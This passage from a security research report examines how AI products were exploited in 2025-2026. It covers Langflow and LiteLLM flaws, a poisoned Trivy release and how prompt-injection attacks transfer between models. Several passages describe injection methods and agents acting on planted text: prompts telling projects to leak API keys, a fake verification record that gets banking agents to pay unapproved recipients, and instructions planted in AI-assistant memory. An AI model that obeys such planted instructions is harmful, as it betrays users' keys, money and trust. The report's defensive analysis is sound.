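| CVE-2026-9198 | Fixed in version 1.10.1, July 2026 | Early August 2026 | By early August 2026 |
| CVE-2026-33497 | Fixed in version 1.7.1 | Not listed by 27 August 2026 | From 19 August 2026 |

The first two flaws are closely related. Both let a stranger run Python code on a Langflow server. Aviral Srivastava found the second by studying the maintainers' fix for the first and noticing the same problem in another part of the program. Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) notes that attackers could have found it the same way, but describes this as less likely.

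Nobody had published attack code for the second Langflow flaw, but the advisory was detailed enough for attackers to write their own. According to Sysdig's timeline in Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns*, scanning began after about 20 hours, attacks within 21, and theft of files containing keys after 24. CrowdSec dates version 1.9.0 to 14 April, four weeks after the advisory, so the earliest victims apparently had no finished update to install and could only switch off the vulnerable part or take the server off the internet.

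In late June, ten weeks after the fix, Sysdig saw an attacker using the flaw again. The attacker also tried CVE-2026-55255, which let any logged-in user run another user's project by supplying its ID number. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026), the attacker ran other people's projects with a prompt telling them to leak their API keys. The attacker used a software flaw to gain access and an instruction to a model to seek the keys, so the case counts as both a software exploit and a model exploit.

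Attackers may still be using the oldest flaw as well. Social media posts collected on Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) in November 2026 describe an attacker using the flaw to look for AI keys, 19 months after its disclosure. The target was a decoy run by the security firm VulnCheck, so nobody lost anything, and the posts are weak evidence on their own. But an attacker would have little reason to try such an old flaw if it never worked.

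A system can remain exposed after its owner installs a fix. CVE-2026-33497 lets a stranger read the secret key that Langflow uses to sign its login tokens. Anyone who copied the key before the update can still use it to forge tokens unless the owner replaces it. CrowdSec saw 275 internet addresses try to exploit this flaw in 13 days, but that count doesn't show how many servers they got into.

Some attacks fail, and the attackers then try other flaws. The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who used an agent running on a DeepSeek model. The agent tried to exploit CVE-2026-33017, but the targets' restrictive settings blocked it, so it looked up other known flaws to try. In all, the hacker tried to attack more than 460 targets.

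Attackers have exploited a flaw in LiteLLM as well as in Langflow. LiteLLM is a gateway that gives a company a single connection to many providers' models. In September 2026 CISA added the LiteLLM flaw and six others to its catalogue of exploited flaws, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). Despite the article's title, not all seven flaws concern AI, since one was in products from SonicWall, which makes firewalls.

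### TeamPCP and the poisoned packages

Attackers can also plant flaws in software themselves. On 19 March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP took over parts of Trivy, a free program that checks software for security holes. The group published a malicious version and redirected existing version labels to code that stole passwords and keys. A company whose systems fetched Trivy by one of those labels could therefore receive the malicious code without changing anything.

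Trivy was a useful target because developers run it on the systems where they build their software, and those systems often hold the keys needed to publish it. The Trivy theft probably led to the next attack, in which malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. The security firm Wiz found LiteLLM in 36% of the cloud environments it monitors, so many companies could have been exposed, but far fewer will have installed a malicious version in the short time it was available.

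LiteLLM can hold keys for several AI providers at once, which makes it both useful and an attractive target. Its maker, BerriAI, paused new releases and hired Mandiant to review its security.

TeamPCP's next steps, as Google describes them, had little to do with AI. The group used a program called SANDCLOCK to extract cloud keys and GitHub tokens, then made money from them by working with ransomware and extortion gangs. Google also observed attackers trying to move from the compromised AI software into the rest of the victim's network. It warned that the LiteLLM theft could expose many AI keys, and that an intruder with access to a company's own AI tools could use them to find and copy sensitive files.

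Poisoned add-ons for agents work in a similar way. In February 2026, researchers at VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, reported malicious packages posing as skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent with broad access to its user's computer. OpenClaw's public marketplace now scans every submitted skill. This should catch crude malware, but a skill that contains no malware can still do damage by handling passwords carelessly.

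### Old holes, found faster

In November 2026, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said that attackers are for the most part still going after "known, unfixed issues" rather than using groundbreaking new methods, but much faster and on a larger scale, according to the Hindustan Times. The group also wrote in a report that month that the mechanics of break-ins "remain the same", with stolen credentials and unpatched systems as examples, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*.

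*The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, Google's announcement of the report, sounds much more alarming than the report itself. It describes attackers whose AI systems watch for software updates, work out which flaw each update fixed, and build an attack on that flaw with no human involved. The two accounts are compatible because these attacks target flaws that have already been fixed.

According to Google's report, language models are particularly good at this task because the attacker has little material to compare: the code before the fix, the code after it, and the release notes. Finding an unknown flaw requires a much wider search. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* describes a system called exploit_agent that carried out the whole sequence automatically, apparently against French media, entertainment and education websites. Information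 Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* reports that in August other attackers used language models to test known flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing office printers, and then attacked hundreds of organisations.

Hultquist's statement is a judgement based on a great many cases, but Google published no percentage to support it. The statement also covers break-ins in general. PaperCut is not an AI product, so that campaign is evidence about attackers who use AI rather than about weaknesses in AI. Hultquist went on to recommend "agentic defence", and Google has a commercial interest in that advice because it sells automated defences.

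Still, the cases above fit his description well. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) found that stolen or misused identities played a part in 83% of cloud compromises of all kinds. An attacker who can buy a working key, or find one in an open folder, has little need to discover a new flaw. In May, however, Google reported that criminals had probably used AI to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool.

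## Why does a weakness found in one industry work in the next?

A stolen key or an unpatched server is as useful to a thief at a hospital as at a bank. A trick that fools a bank's AI assistant can also fool a hospital's, despite their different instructions, data and jobs, because the two often run on the same model or on models that make similar mistakes. Developers also copy each other's designs, and criminals reuse attacks that have already worked.

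### A few models behind many products

The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 63% of surveyed firms had built internal workflows on outside companies' models. OpenAI supplied 76% of the firms, Google 57% and Anthropic 35%, and many firms used several suppliers. The same three companies sell to hospitals, shops and law firms.

Two firms with the same supplier may use different versions of a model, add their own filters, or give the model different tools, so their weaknesses aren't identical. But neither can repair the model itself, and both may know little about it. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members discussing how little firms can see of a model's design and how little control they have over updates, which often come at short notice. An update that introduces a vulnerability can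 expose many firms at about the same time.

Switching to a different supplier's model gives limited protection because the new model may make the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies pick the same wrong answer more often than chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a test of twelve models on 224 programming problems, in which programs written by different models tended to fail the same tests. Combining five programs by majority vote gave less than half the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently.

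*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that how alike models look depends on what the analyst expects of independent models. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, and both are wrong on 5%. If all the questions were equally hard, independent models would both be wrong on only 1%, so these two would look too similar to be independent. But if all the mistakes fell in the hardest fifth of the questions, each model would be wrong on half of that fifth. Independent models would then both be wrong on a quarter of it, which is 5% of all the questions and matches the observed overlap.

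Wrong answers are indirect evidence about attacks. Trying an attack that worked on one model against other models is more informative.

### Trying one model's attacks on another

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on attacks from a public contest. The 464 contestants planted instructions in material an agent would read, and usually had to keep the user from noticing. The 41 scenarios included online shopping, healthcare, finance and programming. Of about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, 8,648 succeeded. The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others.

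Attacks that had beaten a strong model often worked on other models too. Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to fool, and the 44 attacks in the sample that had fooled it worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same asymmetry. When an attack hijacked GPT-5 on some task, it also worked on other models on that task 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that had hijacked DeepSeek-R1. An attacker who wants to reach many products would therefore do better to develop attacks against the best-defended model.

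The contest also produced an attack template that worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios with only minor changes. This is the most direct evidence that an attack can move between industries, although the industries were simulated. Contestants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers usually lack. They could also adapt a successful attack on one model for use on the next, which may have made attacks look more transferable than they are.

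A newer study is less alarming. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) took attacks that people had written to win prize money from a simulated bank and replayed them against 14 current models. In the relevant part of the test, the agent was allowed to pay only approved recipients. Of 2,809 attacks, 73 got at least one model to pay somebody else when Uchibeke replayed the attacker's full series of messages. Of these, 33 worked on one model, 28 on two, and 12 on three to five.

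These counts imply that an attack had about a 0.3% chance of working on any given model. If it had already worked on one model, its chance of working on another was about 9%. So an attack that worked on one model usually failed on another, but it was still far more likely to work there than an attack picked at random.

Most of that overlap came from a single trick. Attackers wrote a fake record into their messages, which made it look as though the bank's software had already verified the recipient. Eight sessions produced 103 attempts of this kind, and they accounted for 111 of the 130 successes in the full replays. No single attempt beat more than five models, but the trick in its various wordings beat seven, from five different companies. Uchibeke's company makes a check that compares each payment with a fixed list of recipients, and with that check switched on, the trick never worked.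 (He has an interest in this result, but it is hardly surprising, since the check ignores the conversation.)

*CounterSteer* (2026) reports a similar overlap in another set of human-written attacks. The same attacks succeeded on two unrelated models 62 times, when about eight would be expected if the models failed independently.

Attacks that a computer has tuned to one model usually fail on others. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), strings of text optimised against a small Qwen model worked on a larger Qwen model 25% to 36% of the time, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attack can fail even on a new version of the same model. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), attacks developed against one generation of Google's Gemma models succeeded on the other generations only 1.4% to 7.9%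 of the time.

The most likely explanation is that an attack's exact wording often fails on a different model, but the idea behind it still works. An attack that exploits a quirk of one model fails on models without that quirk. A fake verification record exploits a tendency many models share, which is to treat as true whatever their input says has already happened. A firm that changes models after an attack will probably stop that attack, as Uchibeke notes, but the change won't protect it against attacks in general.

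### The same design in every code editor

Products can also share a weakness because their makers built them the same way. The Hacker News (2025) describes more than 30 flaws that the security researcher Ari Marzouk found in AI coding tools over six months. Of these flaws, 24 have CVE identifiers. Every tool he tested was vulnerable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'*. The tools included GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Gemini CLI and Claude Code, which come from four companies.

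According to Marzouk, the problem arose because the makers added AI to existing code editors but kept treating the editors' old features as safe. For instance, an editor might automatically contact any web address listed in a project's settings. This does little harm while only the developer changes the settings. But an AI agent that obeys a planted instruction could add an attacker's address with stolen data in it, and the editor would then send that data to the attacker.

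Coding tools spread such flaws to every industry that writes software. Garvey and colleagues found that software engineering is the financial industry's most mature use of AI, with 42% of firms reporting full deployment. An attacker could therefore get into a bank through its programmers' tools without knowing anything about banking.

### Planted recommendations from 14 industries

It is usually hard to show that attackers copied each other, but Microsoft (2026) found a case where many of them used the same ready-made tools. Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already typed in. Some companies added an instruction to this request, telling the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this to its memory, it may favour the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button.

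Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind. They came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were legitimate businesses, and one was a security firm. Microsoft traced the practice to free software and website plugins that their makers advertise as a way to get noticed by AI. Marketing departments can use these tools without knowing anything about prompt injection.

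The 14 industries are those of the companies that planted the instructions. The people affected could work anywhere, since anyone might ask an assistant to recommend an accountant or explain a symptom. Microsoft doesn't say how many assistants stored the instructions or changed their advice. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours reported earlier no longer worked in Copilot. The finding is strong evidence that the attempt spread across industries but weak evidence that it caused harm.

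(The summary in OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), which software wrote, gives the number of companies as "over 50". It seems to have confused the prompts with the companies.)

### One scam, many trusted faces

Deepfake fraud is the best-documented example of a template that criminals reuse. They imitate the face or voice of someone the victim trusts, use the fake to ask for money or recommend a product, and collect the payments. To move to another country or product, they mostly need to imitate someone else.

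Voice&Data reports that the security news site Cybernews sorted the AI Incident Database's 346 entries for 2025 and found that 179 involved impersonation by synthetic video, voice or images. These included 107 of the 132 fraud cases. A woman in Florida lost $15,000 to a caller who imitated her daughter's voice, and a British widow lost about £500,000 to someone posing as the actor Jason Momoa.

Atherton (2026) describes in *AI Incident Roundup* how scammers adapt the scam to locally trusted figures. The table shows some reported cases from his two roundups covering February to July 2026.

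| Country | Person imitated | What the scammers were selling |
|---|---|---|
| Albania | An emergency doctor and a journalist | A "miracle" cream |
| Kosovo | A cardiologist and a journalist | A product for high blood pressure |
| England | Hospital clinicians | Weight-loss patches |
| India | Finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman | A high-return investment |
| Ireland | Prime minister Micheál Martin | An investment called "Quantum AI" |
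| Canada | Prime minister Mark Carney | Cryptocurrency |

The advertisements in the Albanian and Kosovan cases are nearly the same, but with a different doctor. Some criminals also share tools. Atherton's roundup for May to July lists a platform called 007TG, reportedly used by scam networks linked to $75 million in proceeds.

These scams repeatedly exploit people, but most of them, like the polite invoice reminders in the earlier example, misuse models that work as their makers intended. Some scammers may have had to get around a video generator's refusal to imitate a real person, which would count as exploiting the model. But most of the database's entries don't name the AI system involved, so nobody can use them to estimate how often this happens.

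The distinction affects a large share of recorded incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies 329 of its 426 incidents with malicious actors under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

### When a deepfake has to fool a machine

Identity checks are a harder case, because a deepfake may have to fool software. Many banks ask new customers to film their faces, and a program compares the film with the photograph on an identity document and judges whether a live person is in front of the camera. If a deepfake passes, the scammer has exploited a weakness in a deployed model. (It isn't a language model, but the definition fits.)

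In April 2026, a fraud ring in Ahmedabad reportedly used deepfakes to change the mobile number linked to a businessman's record in Aadhaar, India's national identity system. A thief who controls that number can receive the one-time codes meant for its owner. If the deepfakes got past face-matching software rather than a clerk, the same method might work on any organisation that relies on that software, such as a bank, phone company or government office.

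There is much less public evidence of repeated attacks on banks' identity checks than of deepfakes aimed at people. Atherton's roundups contain dozens of scams that targeted a person and hardly any that targeted an identity check. The scammers who imitated the head of Veriff, a company that sells identity checks, were also trying to fool a person, on WhatsApp. But the shortage of cases is weak evidence that attacks on identity checks are rare. A bank has little reason to announce that its face check failed, and it may not know, because an account opened by a successful impostor looks like any other.

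### Why the next victim doesn't hear about it

Weaknesses would spread less if each victim's lesson reached the next company in time. Often there is no good route for it to take.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied how 264 companies that sell AI products handle vulnerability reports. The study found no public channel for reports at 36% of the companies, and only 18% mentioned AI problems in their policies. Policies that mentioned AI nearly always accepted reports of data leaking between customers. Of the 14 policies that mentioned prompt injection, 10 accepted reports of it, but only 3 of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaking accepted reports of that.

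The companies have some reasonable arguments for leaving jailbreaks out. Google notes in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI believes such problems can't be fixed one at a time like ordinary bugs, although it accepts reports through a separate channel. Some companies, including Cursor, have also fixed AI flaws that their policies never mention. But researchers have less reason to report a flaw if they expect no reward and no reply.

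Shared models make it harder to know whom to tell about a vulnerability. Suppose a researcher gets a travel agency's chatbot to reveal another customer's booking. She tells the agency, which adds a warning to its system prompt and thinks the problem is fixed. If the cause was in the model, its developer needs to know too, and so does a hospital that uses the same model. But the researcher may not know which model the agency uses, and the agency may not think to pass the report on. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies in the agency's position either forward such reports or name their suppliers.

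Company filings aren't much help to the hospital either. Companies on US stock markets must tell investors about risks that could matter to them. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared these filings with 1,901 AI incidents from 2016 to 2026, using 24 broad types of risk. In half of the incidents, the company's filings did not mention that type of risk before or after the incident. For fraud and scams the figure was 42%, perhaps because the victims bear most of the loss. The companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents.

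Company filings now cover more of the risks behind AI incidents. The share of incidents whose type of risk never appeared in the company's filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But readers learn little from a general warning about AI. Of 845 incidents where the company had listed the risk beforehand and kept it in afterwards, nearly nine in ten led to no change or only a vague change in the relevant passage.

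This is only indirect evidence that lessons spread slowly. Filings are written for investors, so a company that leaves an attack out of its annual report may still have privately warned its customers or its competitors' security teams. The sample also excludes private companies, which at that time included OpenAI and Anthropic. But outsiders have few other sources. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems to the authorities, but not to the public.

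### Why nobody can rank the industries

The cases of false pretexts alone ranged from chemicals to insurance, but the public records don't show which industry is most at risk, because they rarely sort cases by industry consistently. MIT's tracker sorts them by type of risk, and Atherton groups them by theme. The fake cardiologist case is also hard to classify. It could belong to healthcare because of the product, to social media because of where the video appeared, or to retail because of the sale.

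The numbers also depend on where people look. Atherton's May to July roundup includes a large cluster of cases from Kosovo because he went through the local news there, and he warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs. An editor especially interested in hospitals could make healthcare look dangerous in the same way.

Comparing risk across industries requires a measure of how much each one uses AI, even if every case is labelled perfectly. If a database had 40 cases from banks and 10 from farms, and banks ran 100 times as many AI agents as farms did, banking would look four times as risky from the case counts alone, but each farm agent would be 25 times as likely to be involved in a case.

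## Are reported incidents and detected misuse rising?

Nearly every public count of AI incidents and misuse rose in 2025 and 2026, but the reasons are much less clear. A count can rise simply because a larger share of cases becomes public, as in the earlier example of the assistant with 10 million conversations.

Nobody knows the recording probability (the chance that an event gets noticed, published and entered) for any of these records. But we can calculate how much that probability would have to change to explain a given rise, and judge whether that change is believable.

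### Incidents that reach the news

The AI Index, Stanford University's annual report on AI, lists 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%. The Cybernews analysis of deepfake scams used a total of 346 incidents for 2025, which would make the increase 48%. The totals probably differ because the analysts checked the database on different dates. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), which republishes the AI Index series, notes that database updates can change figures for past years.

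Late additions tend to make the measured rise larger, because the latest year is usually the least complete. Between May and July 2026, the database gained 148 incidents, numbered 1471 to 1618. Of the first 122, Atherton dates 37 to 2025 and four to 2024. Adding these to the AI Index figures gives 399 incidents for 2025 and 237 for 2024, an increase of 68%.

Backfilling does mislead anyone who counts incidents by the date of entry. The 148 new incidents come to 49 a month, compared with an average of 30 a month for 2025, which looks like a sharp acceleration. But 47 of the first 122 happened before 2026, one of them as early as 2020, and three have no date. If the remaining 26 are similar, about 87 of the 148 are from 2026, or 29 for each month of data entry. The acceleration disappears. (That doesn't mean incidents have levelled off, since editors will be adding 2026 cases for years.)

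At least 15 of the 148 belong to the Kosovo cluster mentioned earlier, and Kosovo has about 1.6 million people. If Atherton searched the local news of other small countries the same way, the yearly total would probably jump.

Media attention is a bigger worry. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that one of the database's editors attributes the rise partly to closer media scrutiny. But reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of harmful relationships with chatbots rose and reports of malicious actors had grown eightfold since 2022. This is rough evidence that broader coverage of AI harm isn't the only cause, since it should have increased reports of every type.

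So a general increase in attention can't be the whole explanation, but attention may have shifted from one kind of incident to another. An editor who wanted stories about biased algorithms in 2021 may now prefer stories about deepfake scams.

The total is also a poor guide to how often models are exploited, because few of the incidents involve exploitation. Atherton puts 27 of the 148 new incidents under scams and impersonation, and only 11 under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Those 11 include some clear cases of exploitation. Someone reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to get a trading bot linked to Grok, xAI's model, to transfer $200,000 in tokens. Someone else hid instructions in a Brazilian labour-court petition to manipulate an AI system called Galileu. But if incidents in this group had tripled and nothing else had changed, the total would have risen by only 15%.

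Incident counts also don't measure the scale of each incident. Booth cites an estimate that Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour around the start of 2026, which is more than the total number of incidents in the database. This followed an update that let people use Grok on photographs of real women and minors.

A monthly count from the OECD's automated monitor tracks news coverage even more closely. The OECD reports that the monitor adds roughly 300 to 900 entries a month. One story can produce many entries, as the Hugging Face break-in did, so a rise in the count is only weak evidence that harm is increasing.

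### Hackers who used AI

The website *AI Hacking Incidents* counts attacks in which the attackers reportedly used AI. It distinguishes between attacks where a person did the hacking with some help from AI and attacks where the AI did at least part of the hacking itself.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI did attack work |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

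Changes in publishing surely explain some of this growth. Five of the 27 entries for 2024 are state-linked groups that used ChatGPT, and all five come from one disclosure by OpenAI and Microsoft that February. AI developers and security firms have since begun to publish such reports regularly, and the site's compilers can presumably find a recent report more easily than an old one.

Individual cases are often thinly sourced. Only 57 of the 289 entries have reports from two or more independent publishers, and another 31 are known only through an incident database.

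Investigators also struggle to detect AI use at all. *AI Security 2026* (2026), from the security firm Sophos, describes an attacker who ran about a dozen AI agents to write malware and test it against security products. Sophos could document this because the attacker had left the whole setup on a device inside a customer's network. If he had kept it on his own computer, Sophos would probably have seen an ordinary ransomware case. In many incidents, AI assistance leaves no trace, so Sophos thinks the true number of AI-assisted attacks is higher than any security firm can prove. The count of known cases could rise simply because investigators get better at recognising the traces, or fall because attackers get better at removing them.

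The increase in the right-hand column is harder to dismiss. Attacks in which AI did some of the work rose from none in 2024 to 13 in 2025 and 79 in 2026, accounting for 66 of the 97 extra entries in 2026. If hackers had often used AI this way in 2024, at least a few cases would probably have come out, because any security firm would have been eager to publish the first one. The number has kept rising even though such cases are now a little less novel.

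Firms may exaggerate, because reporting an "autonomous" attack gets them more attention than reporting an ordinary one. The compilers depend on the firms' descriptions, so any exaggeration could carry over into the count. But exaggeration probably doesn't explain the whole rise from none to 79.

### Riskier accounts at Anthropic

Anthropic's 832 banned accounts offer a different measure: how dangerous the users were, instead of how many there were. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100:

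- up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection
- up to 35 for how much the model could contribute, including how far the product allowed automation
- up to 30 for the actual or potential harm.

Between March 2025 and March 2026, the share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Most accounts were low risk in the first period and medium risk in the second.

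The 832 accounts are a subset of those Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity. Guru and colleagues chose them because investigators had enough detail to match the users' behaviour to ATT&CK techniques. Selecting accounts this way can produce a rise in the data even if misuse is not increasing.

In a hypothetical example, Anthropic bans 1,000 accounts in each half-year, including 200 risky ones. In the first half, investigators have enough detail on 100 of the risky accounts and 200 of the others, so a third of the sample is risky. In the second half, better tools give them enough detail on 180 risky accounts and 140 others, so the risky share of the sample rises to 56% even though the attackers haven't changed.

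Selection could explain the whole rise only if it favoured risky accounts about two and a half times as strongly in the second half as in the first. That is a big shift for six months, but it is conceivable, because a user who spends a week breaking into a network with Claude Code leaves investigators far more to read than one who asks two questions about phishing.

Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the increase. Anthropic detected the Chinese espionage campaign in mid-September 2025, almost exactly halfway through the study, and then improved its classifiers for cyber misuse. If the new classifiers were better at finding people running real break-ins, the second half of the study would contain more of them even if such break-ins had not become more common.

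The score itself seems to be a smaller problem. Accounts earn more points for using an agentic coding tool, so a general move from chat to Claude Code could raise scores even if people's requests stayed the same. But people who used only chat, only the API or only the coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles, which suggests the extra points matter little.

Some other evidence doesn't depend on the score. In the second half, requests for help finding accounts inside a compromised system rose by 8.9%, and requests for help automating data theft rose by 6.2%. Requests to develop malware and other tools fell by 12%, and requests for phishing fell by 8.6%. This fits a move from preparing attacks to carrying them out. The changes are fairly small, though, and come from the same selected accounts. *AI Hacking Incidents* shows a similar move, but its sources include Anthropic's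 own disclosures, so the two are not fully independent.

Guru and colleagues also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from the percentages, because the share of risky accounts can rise while their number falls. For example, the share would rise from 33% to 56% if one sample had 231 risky accounts out of 700 and the next had 56 out of 100.

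Some of the rise is probably real, but the jump from 33% to 56% is a poor estimate of its size.

### Data that reaches the wrong person

Netskope (2026), a security firm that monitors its customers' AI traffic, reports a rise in what it calls downstream data policy violations, where an AI service returns data that the user or agent isn't supposed to have. Between June 2025 and July 2026, these rose from 12 to 31 a week at a typical organisation, and from 72 to 206 a week among the quarter of organisations with the most cases.

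Most of these cases probably involve no attacker. For example, a company might connect its assistant to a shared drive without noticing that the drive contains payroll records. When an employee asks how bonuses work, the assistant's answer could then include a colleague's salary. Netskope attributes such violations mainly to staff trying to get their work done. It also counts some cases that involve no secrets, such as a chatbot writing source code at a company that approved it only for other tasks.

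The rise is most likely due to companies connecting AI to more of their data, such as payroll records, which assistants can reveal only if they have access to them. Over ten weeks in 2026, the number of people using remote MCP connections, which link models to outside tools and data, rose by 250%, and the traffic rose by 375%. Organisations are also using AI more overall, with typical weekly prompts up from 1,498 to 4,731, so the number of violations could grow even if the harm per use stayed the same.

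Better detection is a less convincing explanation. Downstream violations rose by 158%, while the violations Netskope counts in the other direction, where staff or agents send sensitive data to an AI service, rose by 57%, from 44 to 69 a week. If Netskope had simply become better at spotting sensitive data, the two would probably have risen at more similar rates.

Two other things could have inflated the figure. Each company writes its own rules, so a company that tightens them will record more violations from the same answers. The data also come from a subset of Netskope's customers, and the mix of companies in that subset may have changed over the year. Still, it seems likely that people are seeing more data they shouldn't.

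### What 54% of respondents meant

In May 2026, Check Point published a survey of 1,042 cybersecurity and IT professionals, of whom 54% reported an "AI-related security incident". It would be easy to conclude that attackers had used AI against half of all companies, or had attacked their AI systems. IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced ‘AI-related security incident’* lists what the category contained:

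- unauthorised use of AI, 41%
- AI-generated content used in an attack, such as phishing or a deepfake, 37%
- sensitive data leaked to or through an AI service, 32%.

The parts add up to 110%, so many respondents must have reported more than one. An accountant who pastes a client's spreadsheet into her personal ChatGPT account could count under both the first and third.

If the percentages refer to all respondents, at least 17% had an "incident" but no attack that used AI-generated content (54% minus 37%). The 37% figure mostly reflects attempts to deceive people. None of the three categories requires anyone to exploit a weakness in a model, although some of the data leaks may have involved one.

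The 41% figure for unauthorised use may be too low. Verizon's annual study of data breaches, cited by IT Brew, found that 67% of users reached AI services through non-corporate accounts on company devices. If that is typical, almost every large company has some unauthorised use, and the 41% includes only those that noticed it.

Another 24% of respondents couldn't see enough of what was happening to know whether they had had an incident. If half of them bought monitoring software and found one, the share reporting an incident would rise from 54% to 66% even if no new incidents had occurred. A single survey also can't show a rise, which would require asking similar people the same questions in at least two different years.

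### Twice as many software flaws

Software vulnerabilities are a useful contrast because analysts have separate counts of the flaws that people find and the flaws that attackers use.

The number of recorded software vulnerabilities (CVEs) has more than doubled since 2025. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November. CVE.ICU, a separate tally, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. In June, an international association of incident-response teams expected about 66,000 for the whole of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

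*There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) reports that Microsoft issued about 100 vulnerability advisories a month before June, then 975 in September and 1,415 in October.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge in reported software flaws to people searching code with AI. For example, a July update to Google's Chrome browser fixed 433 flaws, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier, and Google had found 401 of the 433 itself, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). Many of those flaws had probably been in the browser for years, so the surge doesn't mean that software became twice as bad in a year.

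Record-keeping also contributed. Help Net Security reports that GitHub and VulnCheck expanded their cataloguing and added old records. Zero Day Clock (2026), a public scoreboard for software flaws, notes that more organisations may now issue CVE identifiers. When the published count dips, it is often because the people who process the reports are on holiday or ill.

The number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has risen much less. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 entries to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, and KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts additions to the US government's list.

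| Count | 2025 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Published flaws (CVE.ICU) | 48,150 | 97,664 by 14 November | 103% |
| Newly listed as exploited (VulnCheck) | 884 | 1,363 by mid-November | 54% |
| Newly listed as exploited (US government) | 224 | 324 by 27 November | 45% |

VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws and that this share is stable, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). The share has been stable during 2026, but it is down from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 (VulnCheck, *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, 2026) and from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023 (Garrity, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, 2026).

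The percentage is also easy to misread. VulnCheck divides the number of flaws it newly lists as exploited in a period by the number published in that period. Many of the exploited flaws are older, so 1.4% isn't the share of this year's flaws that attackers have used. Zero Day Clock doesn't calculate this share because issuing identifiers more freely lowers it even if attackers behave as before.

The total number of flaws doubled while the share exploited stayed stable, so many more flaws were exploited. In July, Business Standard reported no increase in the US government's list, so most of the list's 45% growth must have come later in the year.

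Growth in VulnCheck's own list seems to have sped up even more. The list gained 495 flaws in the first half of 2026 and 868 in the following four and a half months, more than twice the earlier monthly pace. But Zero Day Clock, which combines VulnCheck's list with several others, had only 674 for the first eight months. Either the pace jumped in the autumn, or the two count flaws differently. It is clear enough that the pace has risen, but not by how much.

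Reporting lag affects these lists too, because evidence of exploitation often appears months or years after a flaw is published. Garrity avoids this problem by counting only the flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication. There were about 200 in the first half of 2026, against 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. So early exploitation did not surge along with discovery, at least until June, but the busiest months for new flaws came after that.

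Attackers don't seem especially likely to exploit flaws that people used AI to find. Of the 1,061 such flaws that Garrity identified, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general.

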